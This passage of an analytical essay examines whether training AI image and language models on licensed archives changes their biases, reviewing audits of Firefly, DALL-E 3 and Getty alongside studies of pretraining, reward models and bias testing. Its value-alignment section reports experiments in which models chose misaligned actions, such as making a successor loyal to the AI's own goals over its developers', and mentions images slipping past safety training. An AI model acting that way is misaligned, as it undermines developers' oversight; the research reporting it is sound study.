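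The correction may also apply to only some requests. Adobe's example of a request that triggers it is the single word "woman", and Firefly might handle a more specific request, such as one that names a disease, differently. However, Firefly drew both women and men with prostate cancer, and both with eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, which is one sign that it corrected these requests too. Wiegand and colleagues speculate that the developers' attempts to balance the sexes caused these errors.

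Firefly could also have produced these pictures because it had learned too little about the diseases. It got the basic facts right for only two of the 14 diseases that mainly affect a particular age group, sex or ethnic group, fewer than any other generator. If it had learned little about what "eclampsia" or "prostate cancer" means, it may have drawn a patient of either sex without any correction. A stock archive made for brochures and websites may contain few pictures labelled with such diseases, so the licensed data could still be the cause, but through a gap in medical knowledge rather than a norm about gender.

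### Even larger reversals in DALL-E 3

Models trained on other kinds of data also produce conflicting results. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* (Choi, Chung and Sun, 2026) tested three image generators on pictures of physicians who specialise in critical care, the treatment of life-threatening illness. Each generator produced 300 pictures of specialists who treat adults and 300 of specialists who treat children in July and August 2024. DALL-E 3 drew 78.3% of the specialists who treat adults as women, compared with 27.3% of attending (fully qualified) physicians in the US specialty. It also drew 90.0% of them as non-White, compared with 45.6% in the specialty.

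Within two months, Gandhi and colleagues found the reverse in the same model's pictures of eye doctors. In those pictures, 93% of the doctors were White and 21% were women.

| Women's share | Adult critical care | Children's critical care | Eye doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| US profession | 27.3% | 49.6% | 27% |
| DALL-E 3 | 78.3% | 77.3% | 21% |
| Midjourney 6.0 or 6.1 | 9.3% | 20.7% | 43% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 19.7% | 60.3% | Not tested |

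Midjourney and Stable Diffusion drew more women as children's specialists than as adult specialists, as in the real profession. DALL-E 3 drew about the same share of women for both. A correction that chose the gender for nearly every request would produce similar shares, because it would override whatever the model had learned about the two specialties. Choi and colleagues mention bias correction and unrepresentative training data as possible explanations, but say the exact mechanism is unknown.

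Hammad and Sowah (2025) provide more direct evidence that OpenAI has changed users' requests. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, they observed this rewriting during their experiment, in which DALL-E drew more women than men. They also noticed that Meta's Emu used information about the user when they requested pictures through WhatsApp.

It isn't clear why such a correction would change the critical-care specialists and leave the eye doctors mostly White and male. Choi and colleagues began with "Please generate an image of a physician", while Gandhi and colleagues asked for a profile photo of a specialist in North America. The wording may matter, and so may the app each team used to reach the model. The direction of the skew isn't consistent even within one branch of medicine. *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*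 reports that, on average, men made up 68.5% of the anaesthesia, pain and intensive-care staff in 4,400 pictures from four generators, including DALL-E 3.

A difference of 30 percentage points between two studies of Firefly therefore isn't a sign of anything unusual about licensed data. DALL-E 3, whose training wasn't limited to a licensed archive, had a White share that differed by 83 points between the adult critical-care specialists and the eye doctors.

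### Few tests of newer licensed models

Both studies that include Firefly used versions available in 2024. No one appears to have published a comparable count of the people drawn by Firefly Image 4 or 5, or by any generator from Bria or Getty. The three large audits include no models from Adobe, Bria or Getty. Contreras tested 13 commercial generators in the summer of 2025, from companies including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) covers 51,300 pictures from 27 systems, the newest released in 2026. Mucher, Pham and colleagues tested Google's Imagen 4 Fast and versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026).

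Bria published a comparison of its version 3.2 with Firefly 4 and other models, in which Firefly came last for overall quality. The comparison comes from a competitor, and a quality ranking doesn't measure who appears in the pictures.

The audits show that a single new figure for Firefly would be hard to interpret. In Contreras's test, the share of men ranged from 46.7% for Runway's Gen-4 to 73.3% for Recraft V3. With only 75 pictures per model, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 or 11 percentage points. A licensed model that drew 55% men would fall well within the range of the others, and the figure alone wouldn't show whether its archive, its captions or a correction produced it.

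A model can draw men and women about equally often and still over-represent White people. Contreras found that 57.3% of the people Imagen 4 Fast drew were men, close enough to half that the difference could be due to chance. Mucher and colleagues classified the same model's pictures by race and compared them with public demographic data for places, occupations and surnames. Imagen over-represented White people more than the other two models in the study did, and its skin tones were lighter and more uniform. Firefly's pictures of patients also showed almost equal numbers of men and women but few people who weren't White.

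The best evidence about Getty's generator comes from its April model card, in which Getty Images (2026) acknowledges "some imbalances" in how gender and ethnicity relate to occupations in the training data. In its July training summary, the company called the same pictures diverse and didn't mention the imbalances. Both descriptions could be true, because an archive can have many pictures of women and many of engineers but few of women who are engineers.

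Getty says it uses "custom prompting" and "custom model design" to counter these biases, and that the biases may still occasionally appear. It doesn't explain either method. Custom prompting presumably means adding something to the user's request, as in the corrections to Firefly and DALL-E. If so, even a careful count of Getty's output would measure the combined effect of the archive and the correction.

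### What can be traced to the licensed pictures

Getty's statement and Adobe's account of early Firefly are good evidence that a mostly or fully licensed collection can still contain or produce occupational stereotypes. Both companies market their generators partly as responsibly designed, so they have little reason to invent this problem. But neither gives figures or compares its collection with a web scrape. Their admissions support the claim that models learn skews from licensed archives, but don't show that these skews differ from those a model trained on scraped images would learn.

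Firefly's racial mix can't be attributed to its archive in the same way. The White share was 87% in the study of patients and at most 57% in the study of eye doctors, and Adobe has described a correction that changes the racial mix by region. Neither result shows whether training on stock photography makes the people in a model's images more or less diverse.

Weight is a more promising feature for seeing the effect of the training pictures, because Adobe describes its correction mainly in terms of ethnicity, race and gender. Raters judged 96% of Firefly's patients to be of normal weight, compared with 63% of the general population. But the figure was 93% for both Midjourney and Meta and 88% for Bing, so most of the skew is common to all four generators and can't simply be blamed on stock photography's preference for slim models. The raters also saw only faces, which make weight hard to judge.

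Firefly also drew eye doctors as younger than they are in America, with 76% under 50, while 46% of American eye doctors are under 55. Its results were close to those from the open web, where search engines returned 73% under 50. DALL-E 3 and Midjourney drew even younger groups, with 92% and 97% under 50.

Props and settings might reveal more about the archive, since developers have less reason to correct them. Stethoscopes appeared in 17% of AI-generated pictures of eye doctors and 2% of those from search engines. This resembles stock photographers' habit of identifying people by typical attributes, but Gandhi and colleagues give the figure for all four generators together, so it isn't specific to Firefly. AlgorithmWatch thought Firefly's political rallies looked American even when the flags were German or Spanish. An archive made for an international market could have that effect, although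 Midjourney's presidential candidates looked American too.

Facial expressions would allow a clearer comparison, because studies of stock pictures have repeatedly found very few unhappy people. Wiegand and colleagues recorded the expressions of the generated patients, and some of Firefly's looked sad, anxious or in pain. Their article compares expressions between women and men and between racial groups, but doesn't give the share of each generator's patients who look happy. The researchers offer the pictures on request, so someone could check whether Firefly's patients smile more than Midjourney's.

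## What follows for value alignment

Value alignment means getting AI systems to act in line with human values. An image generator that draws too few male nurses is inaccurate or unfair, but this becomes a value alignment problem if a model also steers men away from nursing. Getting from skewed depictions to steering depends on the last two premises of the argument, which are that the depictions a model reproduces work as norms in its behaviour and that later training doesn't remove those norms.

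### From depictions to choices

The best evidence that depictions can guide a model's choices comes from text about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens, mostly web text, and the models differed only in their training text about AI. For one model, the researchers removed most documents that discussed AI. For two others, they added invented news articles, research papers and science fiction that showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other. These additions made up about 1% of the training text.

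They then had each model play an AI assistant choosing between two actions in each of 4,174 dilemmas. In one, the assistant could make its successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the dilemmas. The team left the rest out of the documents to test whether any effect would spread to them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

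| Training text | Dilemmas the documents covered | Other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Changing about 1% of the training text altered what a model chose, including in situations that the new documents didn't describe. Research on licensed archives lacks this kind of matched comparison.

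It supports premise three less directly than it seems to, though. The documents described the role the model then had to play, whereas a photograph of a nurse contains no instructions for advising a man who wants to become one. The documents also explained why the AI had turned down the other option, so along with examples they supplied reasons and approval, which an archive with few male nurses lacks.

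For proportions alone to work as norms, a model would have to infer "people should do this" from "most people do this". Humans make this inference. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which introduced Delphi, a model that judges everyday actions, cites Bicchieri for the finding that people are more likely to say others should avoid an action if they believe most people try to avoid it. A language model could learn to do the same from human writing, but there is little evidence that it does. Sivaprasad and colleagues, who found that the numbers GPT-4 gives spontaneously lean towards the ideal, report a similar lean when the model judges how typical an example is. In those judgments, ideas about what is good changed what the model treated as normal, which is the opposite of the effect premise three needs.

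The best objection to the premise is that models can separate what will happen from what should happen, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did when it predicted unequal treatment but recommended equal treatment. Jang and colleagues found that models can describe a distribution correctly and still fail to follow it, so a model's default outputs can be skewed even when it has no mistaken belief about the distribution.

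Training on Chinese state news articles, which were written to persuade, changed a model's judgement of whether China is a democracy. Text that expresses approval can therefore change a model's judgements. No one has tested whether skewed proportions can do so without any expressed approval, which is mostly how stock photographs are skewed.

### Models that handle pictures and text

Many chat models now learn from pictures as well as text, so skewed photographs could affect the advice they give. To test this, researchers would have to train two models on the same text but different pictures, then compare their advice. No such experiment seems to have been published. Researchers have instead taken trained models and varied whether a question comes with a picture.

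In some tests, models were less fair when given images than when given text. *Edu-MMBias* (2026), a benchmark set in schools and universities, found that GPT-4o showed negligible bias when given written descriptions of people but far more when given images, especially on race, social class and health. *Melange* (2026) put matched questions to 23 open models and found that fairness scores fell by 0.291 on average when information was presented in images instead of text. The drop depended on the model family and not simply on model size.

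*Edu-MMBias* interprets its result as a "backdoor" through which pictures reactivate stereotypes that safety training had suppressed only for text. If that's right, the result supports both premises, because associations learned from training pictures would be affecting judgements where post-training hadn't reached. But the stereotypes could equally have come from text, with the pictures only helping them get past the safeguards.

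Other experiments suggest that adding any picture can change a model's output. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) measured gender bias in social situations with the full image, with no image and with a blank one. Removing the image generally left the direction of the bias unchanged, so at least part of the bias came from the text. On one measure, a blank image made every model favour men, including four that favoured women in the other two conditions. Those four can't have switched because of anything they recognised in the image, since it depicts nobody.

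Results on moral dilemmas are similarly mixed. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models grew less reluctant to accept deliberate harm, or to act selfishly, as dilemmas moved from text to captions to images. One such score for Llama 3.2 90B rose from −0.42 with text to −0.24 with captions and +0.06 with images, where a negative score means reluctance. Part of the shift therefore appeared before images were used. *ABHBench* (2026) asked models whether to sacrifice an android for information, first as plain text and then as a chapter of a video game with images and a story. GPT-4.1 mini went from always sacrificing the android to never doing so. Across models, adding images made a statistically significant difference in 13 of 35 comparisons, but not always in the same direction.

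If pictures consistently moved a model's judgements toward one set of norms, we would expect the shifts to agree more than they do. These studies show that image input can change moral choices, which is a good reason to test models with pictures, but they provide very little evidence about how training on a different photo archive would affect those choices.

### How much post-training overrides

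Premise four has better evidence, nearly all of it from text. Tice and colleagues gave their four models identical post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When also instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training data included text about well-behaved AI.

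After post-training, the model that had earlier been trained on text about badly behaved AI chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model did. The earlier training still affected the outcome, but in the opposite direction to what the text depicted.

When a model is trained on licensed archives also matters. In one experiment, researchers added 500 million tokens about well-behaved AI, less than 0.1% of the training text, at the very end of the main training. The post-trained model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they spread ten times as many tokens throughout training. A developer that saves licensed news or books for the end could therefore give them far more influence than their share of the text suggests, although the documents in the experiment targeted the behaviour under test and a newspaper archive wouldn't.

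The experiment tested only small models, used multiple-choice questions, and left out the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use in post-training. The safety examples used in post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than scheming by the AI itself. More relevant examples might have closed the gap.

Pretraining can also affect post-training through reward models. These are language models retrained to score answers, and many developers use them to teach the main model which answers people prefer. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models that other developers had built from Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They examined which words scored highest as answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based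 models favoured words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

The team then trained its own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. The gap between them narrowed early in training and then levelled off. Roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more were needed to bring the two close together, and models built from Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that much data. Two reward models from another team still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but that team's method is designed to preserve some of the original model's behaviour.

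This is the strongest evidence for premise four, because it concerns something close to values and holds the later training data fixed. Christian and colleagues started from versions of Llama and Gemma that Meta and Google had already post-trained. Post-training could have explained the difference, but they found the same difference in the versions from before post-training. Nobody knows which training documents produced it. Llama and Gemma also differ in much more than their training sources, and one-word answers are a narrow test of values.

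Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) finetuned two pretrained models separately on each model's instruction data. It measured 32 cognitive biases, mostly reasoning errors such as anchoring on an irrelevant number, but also stereotyping. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the internals of seven models before and after post-training. It found that the models already made moral distinctions before post-training, which strengthened some and weakened others.

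*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) provides the best objection. It tracked models' positions on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion during post-training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, changed those positions almost at once. One Llama model trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration, and the change was nearly complete after 9% of the training. The same model became more supportive of immigration when trained on a different set, Alpaca.

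Later training on pairs of better and worse answers usually changed models' values less, because both answers in a pair tended to express similar values, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues did not study pretraining, so they can't say what would have happened to a norm a model had learned strongly beforehand.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether further training can undo a preference. They trained 11 copies of a Llama model on survey answers, varying the share of Democrats' majority answers from 0% to 100% and using Republicans' for the rest. Another round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought every copy back to the middle. Preference training on balanced data left the copies close to where they started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear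 majority of opposing answers. These preferences came from post-training, so those from pretraining might be harder or easier to remove.

Some behaviour hardly depends on pretraining. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) followed 29 models from their base versions to release and recorded which verdicts each abandoned when a user stated the opposite opinion. The match between the verdicts a base version abandoned and those its released model abandoned was typically only 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match.

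These results are consistent if post-training mainly changes a model's behavior on the topics its examples cover. Liu and colleagues found that a new preference also spread to questions outside the training set, but more weakly. Developers write plenty of examples about discrimination and contested politics, so a skew learned from an archive probably has little effect on how the model answers a man who asks about nursing. They have less reason to write examples about who cooks dinner in a short story or whether a dying patient looks frightened, so a norm from the archive is more likely to survive in details like these. For image generators, a correction such as Firefly's can change who appears without changing the rest of the scene.

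Post-training data is another source of norms. Training on WildChat passes on GPT-3.5's neutrality along with its answers. Liu and colleagues found that a student model copied its teacher's political preferences even when the teacher-generated data contained no explicit opinion questions. A developer could therefore license all of its main training text and still import another model's norms through post-training.

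### What a clean archive leaves out

There is a good case for curated data. A generator can't copy abusive images that weren't in its training data, and the scraped dataset LAION-5B contained some of the worst. People in Getty's training pictures signed releases for commercial use, which people in scraped snapshots usually haven't done. A developer that knows where its pictures came from can also remove a supplier's work if it turns out to be mislabelled or synthetic.

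Only the first of these benefits directly concerns what a model learns. Consent matters because of what developers owe to the people in the pictures, but obtaining it doesn't make the pictures more representative. Someone who signed years ago, expecting to appear in a brochure, may not have meaningfully consented to AI training either.

Filtering harmful material out of training data can also have a drawback, because a model may need to have seen such material to recognise it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently filtered text. They measured toxicity with Perspective, a classifier that scores text for insults, threats and obscenity. The strictest filter removed 39% of the web dataset C4. The model trained on the remaining text scored 52.1% lower on producing toxic text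 than a model trained on all of C4, but also 5.2% lower on identifying it. Identification was worse even though the researchers gave every model further training on labelled examples of toxic text. When they removed the least toxic text instead, identification improved by 1.4% and toxic output rose by 15.6%.

Some of the loss in identification may reflect the smaller dataset. The trade-off looks less favourable on the hardest test, a set of hateful posts that people had written to fool classifiers, than it does on average. Toxic output fell a lot and average identification fell only a little, but the score on this test dropped from 84.2 to 75.6.

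The same study suggests that licensed text is not necessarily cleaner. Among the 22 sources in the Pile dataset, books stood out as having more profane, toxic and sexual content, as well as better prose. Novelists write about violence and cruelty, so a developer that bought books to avoid the abuse on web forums might end up with more material that a toxicity filter would flag.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether training on toxic text might even help after post-training. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of C4 plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. 4chan's share of the data rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, with two training runs at each step. The table compares the model trained without 4chan text to the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Scores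 run from 0 to 100, and higher means more toxic.

| Treatment after the main training | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, but after every treatment it was less toxic. "Steering" means shifting the network's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity as it generates text.

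Li and colleagues explain the result by how networks store concepts. A network has more concepts to represent than separate directions, so rare concepts share directions with others. Toxicity is rare in clean text, so suppressing it in a model trained only on such text also disturbs unrelated abilities. With more toxic examples, the network represents toxicity more distinctly, and developers can suppress it more precisely. In support of this explanation, simple classifiers applied to the network's internal activity identified toxic text more accurately in the model trained with 4chan data. The benefit usually levelled off or shrank once 4chan made up more than 10% to 15% of the training data.

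The gains ranged from under two points with supervised fine-tuning to 20 with weak steering. The model had a billion parameters, and the study counted text as toxic if Perspective flagged it, so a large developer can't simply adopt the 10% figure. But Tice and colleagues found that training on text about badly behaved AI led to better behaviour after post-training, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to insults.

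What a model learns about harm depends on the type of licensed archive. A newspaper archive contains many accounts of fraud, abuse and racism, usually written by people who disapprove, so a model trained on it should easily learn what they are. A commercial photo archive mostly leaves them out. An image generator trained on one might produce less abusive imagery but also be worse at recognising what makes an image abusive, which would matter if a developer reused the network to moderate pictures. Nobody seems to have tested this for images. An archive can also contain harm without labelling it, as pictures of babies sleeping in unsafe conditions show. A model trained on such pictures learns to reproduce the danger without learning to recognise it.

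### Whose values an archive carries

Critics of licensed data can argue that it turns commercial judgements into norms that nobody has examined. A developer that trains on a stock agency's archive adopts a portrayal of dying people that results from what customers bought and what the agency's rules let in, even though no one at the agency decided how dying people ought to look. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) conjectures more generally that power shapes knowledge and knowledge shapes the training text, so different ways of summarising a model's likely answers will tend to lean the same way. In a stock archive, that power belongs largely to customers, who for pictures of palliative care include hospices but generally not dying patients.

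Defenders of licensed archives can reply that scraped web data also carries norms that nobody chose. Those norms come from whoever posts most, from search rankings and from image filters built on a narrow group's tastes. Filters for toxic text have the same problem. Longpre and colleagues point out that the training data for Perspective, a toxicity classifier, reflects the values of the people who labelled it. An archive at least has an owner, who can count what it contains, commission what is missing and withdraw what is wrong.

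The defenders are right that the web has no better claim to neutrality. Their point about inspection is weaker in practice. Independent researchers have repeatedly examined LAION's scrapes because LAION published them, and their findings led to a cleaner version. No outsider has published a comparable audit of the 479 million pictures behind Getty's generator. Inspection depends on access, which a licence neither guarantees nor rules out.

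If late training works for pictures as it did for text about AI, a developer could train a model on a small, carefully chosen set of pictures at the end and get much of the effect of adding the millions needed to shift an archive's overall mix. Someone would still have to choose that set, openly making a decision that had been left to the market.

### A request for "a good family"

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a picture of a good family. The request doesn't specify who belongs to the family or what makes it good, so the training pictures determine both.

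Suppose two invented collections each contain 1,000 pictures of families. In the stock archive, 700 show a mother and father with children, and the other 300 show single parents, same-sex couples or grandparents. Photographers want to sell all of them, so 90% of the captions in each group include an approving word such as "happy" or "loving". In the web scrape, 550 show a mother and father and 450 show other families. People online add approving words less often and less evenly, to 20% of the pictures of a mother and father (110) and 10% of the pictures of other families (45).

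| Share showing a mother and father | Stock archive | Web scrape |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures of families | 70% | 55% |
| Pictures with an approving caption | 70% | 71% |

If each generator copies its captions faithfully, both will draw a mother and father about seven times in ten when asked for a good family, but they will have learned different things. The word "good" makes no difference to who appears in the archive, because the archive presents nearly every family as good. In the scrape, the word raises the share of families with a mother and father by 16 points.

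A critic of the archive would point to the first row. A request for just "a family" returns a mother and father more often from the archive than from the scrape, though no customer or photographer decided that this should be the world's default. The critic could add that the archive has hardly any unhappy families for comparison, so the model may learn that a good family smiles in a tidy living room. It may then not count a family that argues and makes up, or cares for a sick relative in a small flat, as a good one.

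A defender of the licensed archive would point to the difference between the rows: the scrape associates approval with one type of family, and the archive doesn't. That association is closer to an injunctive norm and arguably worse than a skewed default. The archive's owner could also soon commission more pictures of other families. But this defence depends on how photographers write captions. If they use "perfect family" only for a mother, a father and two children, the archive has the same fault as the scrape.

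These numbers support both the critic's view of what the archive makes look common and the defender's view of what the scrape makes look good. Machine-written captions, like those used to train Getty's generator, would complicate both positions because they may omit the photographers' approving words or add others. If such a generator also used a web-trained text encoder, it could learn what families look like from the archive and what a good family is from the scrape.

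## What follows for bias evaluation

Researchers developed most bias tests for image generators when the leading generators were trained on web scrapes. The tests check for hateful or sexual pictures and for crude stereotypes, such as drawing every chief executive as a white man. A generator trained on a stock archive should pass the checks for offensive material, because agencies exclude nearly all of it, and correcting its outputs can get it past many of the stereotype checks. Its likely faults are harder to spot: some people and situations rarely appear, different requests produce similar pictures, and scenes contain little besides their subject. Toxicity classifiers trained on web text were similarly unreliable on old books.

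### What testers usually count

*BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most earlier bias tests of image generators centre on occupational stereotypes. Its test adds social relations, such as husband and wife, and 12 pairs of opposite traits, such as rich and poor. It also separates two faults that most tests combine. "Ignorance" means that the generator draws too many people from one group whatever the request. "Discrimination" means that it draws too many people from that group for flattering requests and too few for unflattering ones.

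In the invented example of family pictures, the archive-trained generator draws a mother and father as often with the word "good" in the request as without it, which is closer to ignorance. The scrape-trained generator draws them more often when the request includes "good", which is closer to discrimination. All eight models that Luo and colleagues tested leaned towards discrimination, scoring between 0.63 and 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is neutral. None came from Adobe, Getty or Bria. Training on an archive that shows nearly everyone in a flattering light might move a model's score towards ignorance, but no one seems to have tested this.

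Luo and colleagues recorded only sex, race and age, so their test wouldn't show whether "a poor person" appears in a tidy, sunlit living room. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) covers more of ordinary life, with 160 topics that include actions, emotions, places, family descriptions and life events. It compares 16,000 pictures from two generators with 8,000 from Google Image Search. The topics are useful for finding the faults of stock photography, but the comparison could miss them. Google's results include the stock agencies' own pictures, so a generator that had learned to imitate stock photographs might look normal beside them.

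Testers can also miss bias by asking only for single photographs. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared photographs, storyboards and comics from six generators. On average, 25.9% of the proprietary models' photographs were biased, and the rate was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. A plausible reason is that stories give people roles, such as cooking dinner or coming home from work, that portraits leave out.

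### How many pictures it takes to show that something is missing

A tester who finds no wheelchair users in a sample can't conclude that the generator never draws them. If a feature appears in a share p of all pictures, the chance that n randomly drawn pictures all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a simple approximation:

95% upper limit on the true rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

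Finding 0 in 600 is compatible with any rate up to 0.5%. In a collection the size of Getty's training set, 0.5% would be about 2.4 million pictures.

The same reasoning gives the sample size needed to find a rare feature. A tester needs 299 pictures for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a feature that appears in 1% of pictures, because the chance of seeing none is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 0.05. A feature that appears in 0.1% of pictures requires 2,995 pictures.

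Whether a count of zero suggests bias depends on the reference distribution. If 2% of pictures should show a walking aid, chance would almost never produce none in 600 pictures, so the tester can conclude that the generator under-represents walking aids. If only 0.3% should, chance would produce none about one time in six.

These calculations assume independent pictures, but stock photographs come in batches. Pictures from one shoot usually share the same models and the same room, so five of them tell a tester little more than one does. Survey statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

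effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of pictures from each shoot, and r is how alike pictures from the same shoot are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical in the feature that matters). For 600 pictures from 120 shoots, with r at 0.8, the effective sample size is 143. If the sample contains no examples, the upper limit on how common they are rises from 0.5% to 2.1%.

No such formula can correct a sample of top search results, because the tester doesn't know each picture's chance of being included. A larger sample from the top of the list mainly gives a better description of the highest-ranked pictures.

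Generators are easier to sample than archives, since anyone with access can request 3,000 new pictures. But the results apply only to the wording used in the request. A generator that never draws an older person for "a person on the beach" might draw one for "people on the beach".

Coding errors matter more for rare features. If coders notice only 80% of hearing aids and find none in 600 pictures, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, rather than 0.5%. An automatic classifier that wrongly flags 1% of pictures would flag about six in a sample of 600 that contains no hearing aids, so someone has to check the flagged pictures by hand.

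### Two large tests, and what they would catch

*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) reports one of the most recent tests of occupational bias. The test used 1,057 prompts, in English and German, that asked for photographs of the faces of people in 151 occupations. Some prompts named the job, some described it without naming it, and some asked for a group. DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, FLUX.1-dev and Playground 2.5 each generated four pictures per prompt, 21,140 in total, and software classified the gender and ethnicity of the faces. None of these five generators is known to rely on licensed pictures.

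The results for English prompts followed familiar patterns. Women made up 72% of the faces in healthcare and social services and 14% of those in construction and maintenance. The share of White faces ranged from 43% for DALL-E 3 to 91% for Playground. Switching the prompts from English to German raised Stable Diffusion 3's share of White faces from 68% to 97%, although its training data was the same.

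Klassert and colleagues also scored each generator by how far its gender shares were from an equal split, where 0 means perfectly even. DALL-E 3 did best, at 0.195, which they call nearly optimal. If they calculated the score separately for each prompt, DALL-E 3 may be more balanced than this score suggests. With four pictures per prompt, a perfectly balanced generator would still score about 0.19 on average, because chance would make many of the sets uneven.

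Four pictures per prompt are also too few to show that a generator never draws a feature. A feature that appears in 53% of a generator's pictures for a prompt still has a 5% chance of being missing from all four. Pooling pictures across prompts solves this for features that could appear in any picture, such as glasses, but not for features specific to one job.

Visitors to the project's website also compared generators in 459 "battles", voting on which set of pictures was less biased. They rated DALL-E 3 best overall, but for English prompts they put Midjourney slightly ahead, even though it produced more men and more White people. Voters may find it even harder to judge what is missing from the pictures, since few people would notice that none of four engineers has a hearing aid, even if they easily saw that all four were men.

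Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used "bias" in a much broader sense. They tested 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024 by asking each for pictures of 100 everyday objects, with three pictures per object. Another model captioned the pictures, and the researchers compared the objects in the caption with those in the request:

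hallucination = 1 − (objects in both ÷ objects in either)

If the request mentions an apple and a table, and the caption mentions an apple, a table and a tree, the score is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. A second measure falls when a few unrequested objects dominate the output, which the researchers treat as a sign of bias. A third is the share of pictures in which a classifier fails to recognise the requested object.

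This test could favor a common style in stock photography, the plain white background. A generator that put every apple on one would get a good hallucination score because it would add nothing to the request. The measure of unrequested objects might detect some of this sameness, because it also falls when few kinds of extra object appear.

Two of the 103 models have names that sound relevant to licensing. One, "realistic-stock-photo", had a hallucination score of 0.545, close to the average of about 0.55, and always drew a recognisable object. Its name suggests that someone adjusted it to imitate stock photographs, which is different from training it on a licensed archive. The other, "mitsua-diffusion-cc0", scored 0.743 and missed the object in 9% of pictures, compared with an average of 3%. If its training pictures were all free of copyright, as the name implies, that might explain the worse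 results. Its style is another possible explanation, because Vice and colleagues class it as an art model, and the style of such models often made objects unrecognisable.

The table shows which patterns in stock collections the two tests could detect if a generator reproduced them.

| Pattern in stock collections | BAFIS | Vice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly White people | Yes | No |
| Gender balance that varies by subject | For occupations | No |
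| Few older people | No | No |
| Almost no visible disability | No | No |
| Few unhappy faces | No | No |
| Plain, nondescript settings | No | Partly, for objects |

Some of these gaps would be easy to close. The 21,140 pictures are public, so other researchers could code the faces for age and expression without generating more. They would need new pictures to study settings, because a close-up of a face shows little of the room.

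### Test pictures with the same gaps as the training data

Testing a model that recognises or describes people requires real photographs, and their source affects the result. Suppose 0.1% of the pictures in an archive show a wheelchair user. A developer trains a model on most of the archive and tests it on 10,000 pictures held back from it, about ten of which show a wheelchair user. If the model gets all ten wrong, its accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points, and the developer will probably not notice.

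A test can also favour one model over another if it shares a source with that model's training data. In *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2024) found that their generators did worse than web-trained ones on general photography and paintings as well as faces. The test material for all three categories came from a web-scraped dataset. They also warn that the network that scored the pictures may favour web-trained models because it learned from similar captions. Some of the apparent weakness could therefore come from the test.

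Licensed models can benefit in the same way. MIAP, a set of pictures that researchers use to test fairness, comes from OpenImages, and Adobe trained Firefly on a version of OpenImages. A test of Adobe's models on MIAP might therefore include pictures from their training data.

Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) avoids scraped pictures. It contains 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*). The participants were paid, gave informed consent to this specific use, and can withdraw their pictures at any time. The researchers point out that datasets built from third-party licensed images often lack such consent. Participants reported their own pronouns and ancestry, so nobody had to guess these from a face. 45% of the pictures came from Africa and 41% from Asia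 and Oceania.

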